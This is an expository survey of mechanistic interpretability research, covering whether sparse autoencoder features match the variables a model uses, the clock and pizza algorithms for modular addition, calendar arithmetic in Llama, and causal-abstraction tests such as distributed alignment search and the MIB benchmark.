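The better reply is to test units one at a time. A researcher can predict from a unit's label which outputs should change and which should not, then remove the unit's normal contribution on text where it fires. Removing other, equally active units for comparison helps rule out effects that any disturbance would produce. The Arabic unit passed the basic version of this test. A unit that passes is a direction the model uses in roughly the way the label suggests, regardless of the training seed or how many other dictionaries lack it. A unit may fail even if it accurately describes the activations, because the model may not use that information on the text in question or self-repair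 may hide the effect.

Such tests support claims about particular units, and researchers have tested only a small fraction of the millions of units in a large dictionary in detail. The tests also don't show whether the model itself computes with the same units, because a unit for "blue square" could pass even if later layers use the colour and the shape separately.

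## Does knowing a representation reveal how it is computed and used?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations at one point in a model, without information about how later layers use them. Since early 2025, some interpretability researchers have argued that this is a basic weakness. They make the same criticism of other methods that study activations in isolation, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. These methods find features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed. Such features can differ from features of the model, which are the variables that the model's computations use.

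### Features of the activations and features of the model

Activations can contain patterns in the data that the model does not use. Suppose a network adds two inputs, x and y, and y happens to equal x² in every example, so all the inputs lie on a curve. An autoencoder could learn directions for different parts of the curve, and people could label them accurately. But the network only computes x + y. It applies the same operation to (2, 4), which lies on the curve, and (2, 1), which does not, and returns 6 and 3.

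A model may also use a curve but divide it differently from the autoencoder. Suppose a ten-dimensional activation follows a curve as the age of a person in the text increases from 0 to 100. An autoencoder might cover the curve with 500 directions, spaced according to how often each age occurs. The model might use only 100, most of them for broad age ranges but several for the months around an eighteenth birthday. The two sets would have few directions in common, and we could not tell from the activations alone which set the later layers use.

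Combinations of features cause a similar problem. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. As with the earlier "blue square" unit, training for sparsity would still favour one unit for each of the four combinations. In other cases it favours a separate unit for each feature. For example, if three features from one group and three from another are present at once, 3 + 3 = 6 units are active when each feature has its own unit, and 3 × 3 = 9 when each combination does. In both cases, training favours the sparser description whether or not the model uses it.

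An MLP can also produce activations that vary in ways nothing later depends on. Three neurons are enough to square the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

x² = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 3, the neurons' activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output weights (1, 2, 2) turn them into 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Later layers receive only this sum, so they depend on the activations only through the direction (1, 2, 2). PCA would not find that direction. If the four values of x are equally common, the activations vary most along roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33). With ten neurons, the network could approximate x² over a wider range, but later layers would still use only one of the ten independent directions.

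In a network this small, a researcher can read the output weights. That would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, with each function spread over ten neurons. These sets of ten would overlap, and an autoencoder could find many directions that seem partly interpretable but do not match the ones later layers use.

### Causal tests and useful descriptions

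Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the activations or removing it. This rules out some directions. In the squaring network, adding (2, −1, 0) to the activations changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0. But adding the PCA direction raises the output by about 1 + 1.5 + 0.7 = 3.2, so it would pass a simple causal test even though the network uses a different direction. A direction can pass merely because it overlaps with one that the model uses. To distinguish an overlapping direction from the one the model uses, a researcher has to predict how large the effect should be and what should stay the same.

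Another reply is that researchers may not need the model's own features. To learn how a model responds to red objects, they can combine the effects of "red square" and "red circle" and get the same answer as from a single "red" unit. Human-readable groups of inputs also help with testing. If a model treats all red squares alike, researchers can check a few instead of every one.

Proponents of the original argument reply that the same defence would justify studying raw neurons, which lose no information and can be combined to build any linear feature. They argue that if researchers have to consult later layers to learn which combinations matter, then finding those combinations is the main task of interpretation. This is a good reply if the goal is to explain the computation, but it is less convincing if the goal is only to know which concepts are present, since a list of readable concepts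 is far easier to use than thousands of unlabelled numbers.

The proponents recommend methods that take more of the model into account, such as transcoders, or that decompose the weights directly. They accept that ordinary transcoders have some of the same problems. If an MLP only rotates a curve, a transcoder can still learn a separate unit for each segment, although the MLP applies the same rotation to all of them.

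### Several sets of features in one activation

A layer may not have a single correct list of features at all, because different circuits can read the same activation along different directions. Suppose a model describes animals by size and furriness, and "bear" is the direction (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that recalls facts about bears reads along that direction and gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A circuit that compares sizes reads along (1, 0) and gets 0.8. "Bear", "size" and "furriness" can all be variables that the model uses, but no dictionary can include all three at these strengths. Their sum would be

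1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2)

which is twice the actual activation.

The choice matters more in a larger space. With a thousand animals described by fifty attributes, a diagram based on attributes would need up to fifty connections to show one circuit that recalls facts about bears. A diagram based on animals would need up to a thousand to show one circuit that uses size.

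Some researchers object that a model of this kind has no real concept of a bear, because it cannot separate the animal from its usual attributes. The reply is that the model still has a circuit for facts about bears, but the circuit is hard to recognise in a diagram drawn in terms of attributes. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that a single dictionary can fail but not how often this happens in real models.

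Researchers also debate how much of a model a list of features could describe, even in principle. Good evidence supports the weak claim that models represent many properties as directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that every variable in the computation has its own direction and a meaning people can understand in isolation, so a long enough list would describe the whole model. Few researchers defend this hypothesis explicitly, but a plan to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features depends on it.

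Critics point out that some variables make sense only as part of a procedure. A counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step may have no clear connection to the program's input or output, so examples of text that activate it would not explain it. A system can also act on something it does not represent explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many later positions favoured it, without storing that reason as a separate variable. A complete list of represented concepts therefore may not explain a decision. However, AlphaZero runs this search outside its neural network, so the example does not show that language models work this way.

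### The clock and pizza algorithms

Researchers can study these questions more precisely in small networks that learn modular addition, which works like hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start from the same representation, in which the numbers are evenly spaced around a circle. With 12 numbers, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

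The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A network that stores each angle as a cosine and a sine has to multiply them to do this, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Attention can perform such multiplications, since a head multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is inside the circle, at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. 6 and 7 also add up to 1 (mod 12), and their midpoint is at 195° and a distance of 0.97. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, like a cut across a pizza, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. Here 2 × 15° = 30° and 2 × 195° = 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. An MLP can approximate the doubling with absolute values,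 which ReLU neurons compute easily.

Opposite numbers are a problem for the pizza algorithm. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. This weakness also appears in the logits. With w = 360°/p for addition modulo p, the two algorithms give answer c these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

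For the correct answer, the clock's logit is always 1, while the pizza's depends on how far apart the inputs are:

| Inputs (mod 12) | Correct answer | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every position the same constant weight. Both solved the task and learned circular representations, but their logits differed. In the constant-attention network, the logit for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. When the researchers reduced that network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

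The networks also differed in how their outputs responded to small changes in each input. In the pizza algorithm, the output's gradients with respect to the two inputs should point in the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one. Knowing that both networks placed numbers on a circle would not have revealed this difference.

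According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues tried every possible input to verify that the MLP doubles the angle, but did not explain how it does so. The 2024 paper describes the MLP's method as a form of numerical integration.

### Are they different algorithms?

The contrast between clock and pizza is now in dispute. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two kinds of transformer. They also re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, they examined the inputs, before the ReLU, to groups of MLP neurons that respond to the same circle. These inputs formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, and two dimensions explained more than 99%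 of their variance. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their explanation is that the input to a typical neuron in the first layer is approximately

cos(wₖa + φ) + cos(wₖb + φ′)

where wₖ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, and φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron learns for the two inputs. If the two shifts are equal, a group of such neurons produces a disc. They were nearly equal in both kinds of transformer. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, they often differed, and the neurons represented both circles separately.

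This is strong evidence that the two transformers have similar representations at that point, but weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm. The researchers' own statistics still showed a very strong difference between the two designs on Zhong and colleagues' measure of slopes, although some individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in the ordinary transformer also had an extra term that depends directly on a + b, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinear layer. The original account of the clock therefore seems too simple, but the networks could still process the shared disc in different ways.

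The answer also depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, so if the remainders are 1 and 2, the number must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a similar but approximate way, and the correct answer is the one on which the groups agree. Clock and pizza networks can share this method and still carry out its steps differently, just as two programs can use the same search method with different data structures.

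### Calendar arithmetic in Llama

Language models also arrange days and months in circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B nonetheless works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round a circle of months.

The researchers tested this by taking the part of the residual stream that carries the result of "six months after August" and patching it into an ordinary addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, and the patch never made a month more likely. Patches from different month questions led to 9 and 21, although both stand for September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. More than 60% of these patches produced the predicted sum, including answers that were exactly 100 too high. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months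 made the model answer February.

The model had a circle of months, but not where the guess required it. Probes found the circle at the word "August" throughout the model. At the final position, where the model combines the two inputs, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The patching experiments had already located the result just after the MLP in layer 18.

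That MLP does use circles, but they represent remainders in ordinary arithmetic, such as those after division by 2, 5 and 10, which for 14 are 0, 4 and 4. The layer's contribution to addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues do not explain how later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only one model. Their result shows that an obvious structure in a representation can suggest the wrong algorithm, even when the right one uses a less obvious structure in the same model.

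### Exchanging activations between tasks

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested whether a model can reuse what it computed for one task with a circular representation in another such task. They used nine kinds of cyclic sequence, including weekdays, months, musical notes and letters of the alphabet, and the model had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven of the sequences met their criteria for accuracy and for a circular representation. For each of these seven, they found a small set of neurons in one MLP that was enough to preserve most of that MLP's contribution. The median overlap between these sets was only 12%.

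The main experiment used pairs of tasks. For example, the model might have to name the month two months after March. The researchers set the neurons from the weekday circuit to zero, which made the model less confident in "May". They then set those neurons to their activations from a run where the model counted two days forward from Tuesday, which is at about the same point in the week as March is in the year. For comparison, they used activations from a question with a different step, such as two days back from Tuesday. The score was the recovered share, as in activation patching, with the ablated run as the baseline. They calculated it from the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit.

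Across 42 pairs of tasks, patching in activations from a question with the same step scored 0.651 higher on average than patching in activations from a question with a different step. Both sets of activations came from the same circuit and from a task with a circular representation, so the circular shape alone did not determine whether the patch worked. Desai and Pendharkar also measured how similarly two circuits moved points around their circles, but this finer measure had almost no correlation with the strength of the transfer (0.031).

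The researchers interpret the main result as evidence that the operations have to match, but the experiment does not fully separate an operation from its result. Two days after Tuesday is Thursday, which is at 154° on a circle that starts with Monday. That is fairly close to May, which is at 120° on a circle that starts with January. Two days before Tuesday is Sunday, at 309°, much farther from May. The transplanted activations may therefore have carried the approximate position of the answer instead of the movement that led to it. Only three of the seven circuits also reached the researchers' threshold on new prompts, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, provided too few valid comparisons for the main analysis.

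### Features that dominate the activations

Methods that look for the largest patterns in activations can also miss variables that matter just as much. In *Representation biases*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a small MLP to report two independent properties of its input. One was easy to compute with a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network needed both equally.

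This is possible because a later layer can compensate for size with its weights. Suppose one activation is 3 or −3 depending on the easy property, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the total. A later layer that uses only the sign of each activation can read both properties equally well. PCA would rank the easy property far above the hard one, and an autoencoder that left out the hard property could still reconstruct 90% of the variance.

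The imbalance also makes comparisons between networks misleading. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on several hard properties resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy properties. High similarity between two models' representations may therefore mean only that the models share some simple features.

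Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn simple properties first. Training the harder property first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear property can also have several functionally equivalent representations, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. The main example is a small artificial network, but the researchers found similar biases in transformers and image-recognition networks.

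Causal tests do not completely solve this problem, because researchers usually choose what to test from the features they have already found. Those features may affect the output, as the easy property did, while others remain unnoticed. A full account of the model's behaviour helps show when researchers have missed something, such as when the network can report a property but none of the known features explains how.

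*Representation biases* also gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate value is present, but in a form designed to be unreadable. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which suggests one reason why neural networks might favour simpler representations. Still, it proves that a system can compute with variables that no straightforward analysis of its activations would find.

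### What a representation allows researchers to infer

A representation does limit what later layers can compute. If two inputs produce identical activations everywhere that later layers can read, the model must give them the same output. If a property is present but no linear probe can decode it, as with XOR in the toy network, later layers need a nonlinear step to compute it.

The pizza algorithm provides a test of this reasoning. With a single circle, two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have almost the same midpoint whatever their sum, so the network should fail on those pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, and it solved only 32.8% of problems overall. With three circles, which have different opposite pairs, it solved 91.4%.

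Inferences of this kind rule computations out. To establish which of the remaining computations a model performs, researchers need further evidence:

| Claim about the computation | Evidence needed in addition to the representation |
|---|---|
| Later layers use this variable | An intervention whose size and side effects match a prediction made in advance |
| The model divides its inputs in the same way as a dictionary | The directions that later weights read, or the effects of changing each part separately |
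| The model runs a particular algorithm | A measurement on which the plausible algorithms disagree, such as whether an intermediate result is 14 or February |
| Two tasks share a computation | Successful exchange of activations, with controls that separate the operation from its answer |
| The known features are the only important ones | An account of all the relevant behaviour, including behaviour that depends on low-variance features |

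## How do both kinds of analysis fare in causal tests?

Researchers can test a claim about transformations by ablating everything outside a circuit. They can test a claim about representations similarly, by changing the part of an activation that supposedly carries a variable, such as an intermediate result in a sum, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A 2025 benchmark applies both tests to the same models.

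### Matching a model to an algorithm

The test for variables comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers write the hypothesised algorithm as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each from earlier ones. They then align each variable with part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable in the model always has the same effect on the output as the matching intervention on the network.

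Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the example of adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add to 12, so the carry is 1, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. In an interchange intervention, the algorithm runs on 17 + 25, but the carry is set to its value from 30 + 47. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the answer changes from 42 to 32.

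The researchers then do the same to the language model. They run it on 17 + 25, but set the part of the activation they have aligned with the carry to its value from a run on 30 + 47. An answer of 32 would support the alignment. An answer of 42 would mean the patch had no effect on the output, and 77 would suggest it had transferred the whole sum.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of interchange interventions in which the model and the algorithm give the same output. At 100%, the algorithm correctly predicts the model's output for every intervention tested.

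### Learning which directions carry a variable

Early tests of this kind aligned each variable with a group of neurons, which fails when a variable lies along a direction that mixes neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "p AND q" from two hidden units:

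h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher aligns p with h₁ and q with h₂. The researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces h₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it returns "true". The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and returns "false", so the alignment fails.

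The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activation back, replaces the first number and then restores the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network returns "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, a variable, a place in the network and the number of dimensions to align with the variable.
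2. Take two inputs, a base and a source, and compute what the algorithm would return for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activations. Copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, undo the rotation and let the network continue.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
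5. Repeat over many pairs, then test the rotation on new ones.

With a single dimension, whose direction is a vector v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The part of the activation orthogonal to v keeps its value from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some dimensions set aside for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

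DAS, like a probe, requires the researcher to name the variable in advance, but it is trained to control the model's output rather than to predict the variable.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches. In the network's first layer, DAS found directions for these two intermediate results with 100% accuracy, while the best alignment with groups of neurons reached 73%. In a network of the same size, DAS did no better than chance by the third layer.

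DAS also reached 100% on a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another. The variable was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the researchers could split the directions for this variable almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. BERT still represented the two words separately at that point, and later layers could work out the relation. The same check on the equality network gave results close to chance, so that network had apparently computed the relation already. A perfect score can therefore show that later layers depend on an activation in the predicted way without showing that the model has already computed the variable. Similarly, a probe can decode AND before the neuron computes it.

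### Circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because researchers were testing new methods in ways that made the results hard to compare. It has four tasks: indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB doesn't test every model on every task, since some perform too poorly. GPT-2 small, for example, answered only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Each input has fixed counterfactual inputs, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

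The circuit track asks a method to rank the connections in a model, and then measures circuits of many sizes. Let f(k) be the faithfulness ratio of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges. The two scores are areas on the curve of f against k:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well the circuits do on the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from the full model's performance in either direction, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates the areas from about ten circuit sizes. Suppose f is 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.2 for the larger half. Then CPR is 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 and CMD is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Outperforming the full model in the larger half improves CPR but worsens CMD.

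Circuits with under 10% of the edges occupy only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so both scores depend mostly on circuits far larger than any that people have interpreted by hand.

These are some of the CMD results:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
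| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients on whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

The version of attribution patching with integrated gradients that blends the two inputs' embeddings did best on average over both scores. Circuits of whole components did worse, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

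Another test used a model trained to perform the indirect object task with a specified circuit, so that the edges could be checked directly. AUROC measured how well each method's scores separated real edges from irrelevant ones. A version of integrated gradients that blends activations instead of embeddings did best with 0.81, while the version with the best average elsewhere got 0.71. Exact patching got 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. Plain attribution patching did better with mean ablation than with counterfactual inputs (0.78 against 0.73), although its CMD on GPT-2 small was far worse with mean ablation (0.29 against 0.03). This is only one model, but the results suggest that the method that finds the most faithful circuits is not always the best at finding the right edges.

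*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on the benchmark, held later in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and none was best in every case. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another resampled the training data and discarded edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. There was little left to gain on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where the best entries reduced CMD from 0.03 to 0.02. The method that discarded edges did badly on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45.

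The averaging team's best CPR on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. A value this high means the circuits typically favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model did, which can happen when a circuit omits the negative name movers. Such circuits are useful for finding what promotes an answer, but they poorly describe how the model produces it.

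### Variables in the benchmark

The variable track supplies the algorithm, and the task is to find where the model carries one of the algorithm's variables. For multiple choice, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source question labels them P to S and the second is right. Transferring the position from the source to the base should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, whereas transferring the answer letter should make it answer Q. Because these predictions differ, the test can separate the two variables.

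Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with several other ways to divide up an activation. They used the individual entries of the activation vector (which the benchmark calls neurons, even outside MLPs), principal components and the units of publicly available sparse autoencoders. For each of these, a mask learned from the same algorithm which entries, components or units to transfer. As a baseline, they transferred the whole vector. The accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B are averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

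| What the researchers transferred | Answer position, multiple choice | Answer position, easy science | Country of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Individual entries | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
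| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

The column on cities comes from an extra dataset, RAVEL, in which changing a city's country must leave its continent and language alone.

DAS did best overall, as expected, because only DAS learns its directions from the algorithm. Comparing autoencoder units with individual entries is more informative, since the same kind of mask selected both. Across the benchmark, the autoencoder units did no better than individual entries and often did worse. This is strong evidence against using these autoencoders to locate a variable that a researcher can already define. It is weaker evidence against using them to discover variables that nobody has thought of, which the benchmark does not test.

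On the indirect object task, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the two signals that the S-inhibition heads send, one for the repeated name and one for its position. They scored each way of locating the signals by how well it predicted the logit difference after an intervention. Assigning each signal to whole heads gave squared errors of 2.82 for the name and 2.45 for the position. Using directions from DAS reduced these to 2.08 and 2.20. The signals therefore separate somewhat better along directions inside the heads than across whole heads.

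Every method did poorly on the carry variable. Gemma-2 scored no better than chance, and the best layer in Llama-3.1 reached only 65%. Gemma-2 reads each digit as a separate token, which may explain some of the difference. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may represent it in a way that no set of directions captures. The first explanation would fit Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses remainders when adding. A low score cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it rules out only the alignments that the search could find.

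The only team to enter the variable track of the 2025 competition added nonlinear steps to DAS during training. In Llama-3.1, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 77% to 81% for the answer position in multiple choice. The simpler of the team's two methods scored 53% on the carry, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a more flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

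### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Even a linear patch can produce the right output by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

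Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, even though the patch does not change the third unit. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the disconnected first unit, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant second unit.

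An MLP has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, its output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the indirect object circuit, and in the residual stream just after it. They measured the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect of the intervention.

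| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the "disconnected" part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation did not have the intended effect at all. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after they had replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. In the residual stream, patching the direction worked with or without its disconnected part, which there means the part that the name movers' queries cannot read. Replacing the whole activation worked too. The residual stream at the last token is also a safer place to look, because every earlier update to that position passes through it.

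Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a patch along one direction in an MLP could change "Paris" to "Rome". They also showed that the editing method ROME is roughly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. Without the disconnected part, that intervention almost entirely failed. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where a fact does not seem to be stored.

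### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part.

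Their example is the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right direction. This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length, because the patch gives 5 if the vector is rescaled to length 1. But rescaling also gives 5 for (1, 1, 0)/√2, so neither calculation distinguishes the two directions in this network.

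Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, because rotating the hidden units would swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, a rotation could do this only by mixing the MLP's activations with the residual stream. The case for an illusion therefore rests on the language-model experiments.

Wu and colleagues consider those experiments weak too. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve while the probability of the right name falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for half of the shift is important even if it cannot change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the experiments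 on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it may not work for any other.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Both found a good direction for name position in the residual stream, but almost nothing in the MLP when measured by interchange accuracy. Whatever the effect should be called, a successful patch inside an MLP is weak evidence of a variable if replacing the whole activation does nothing.

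Wu and colleagues also looked for the position signal in the attention heads of layer 8. All the heads together gave an accuracy of about 48%, but each head alone gave 0%, and the two S-inhibition heads in that layer together gave less than 20%. The signal may be spread over more heads than the circuit suggests. However, accuracy exaggerates the spread, because a head that moves the logits without changing the answer scores 0%.

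Researchers can learn more about such an arrangement by disturbing its parts separately and together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Researchers needed both results to show that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other.

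### When the alignment does the computation

DAS uses only rotations, but causal abstraction does not require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that each input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. Another is that every possible output has some activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and produce an activation that makes the network give that output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

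The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects. The maps still reached 100% interchange accuracy. In a small network trained on the equality task, interchange accuracy fell in later layers with DAS but not with nonlinear maps, so where a variable appears to be located can depend on the kind of map.

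Some causal tests are still useful despite these results. When the test sentences used names absent from training, the nonlinear map for the indirect object task failed. Linear maps also followed the model's own progress more closely. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a large nonlinear map worked almost perfectly from the start of training, but linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests that the representations are linear, but they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

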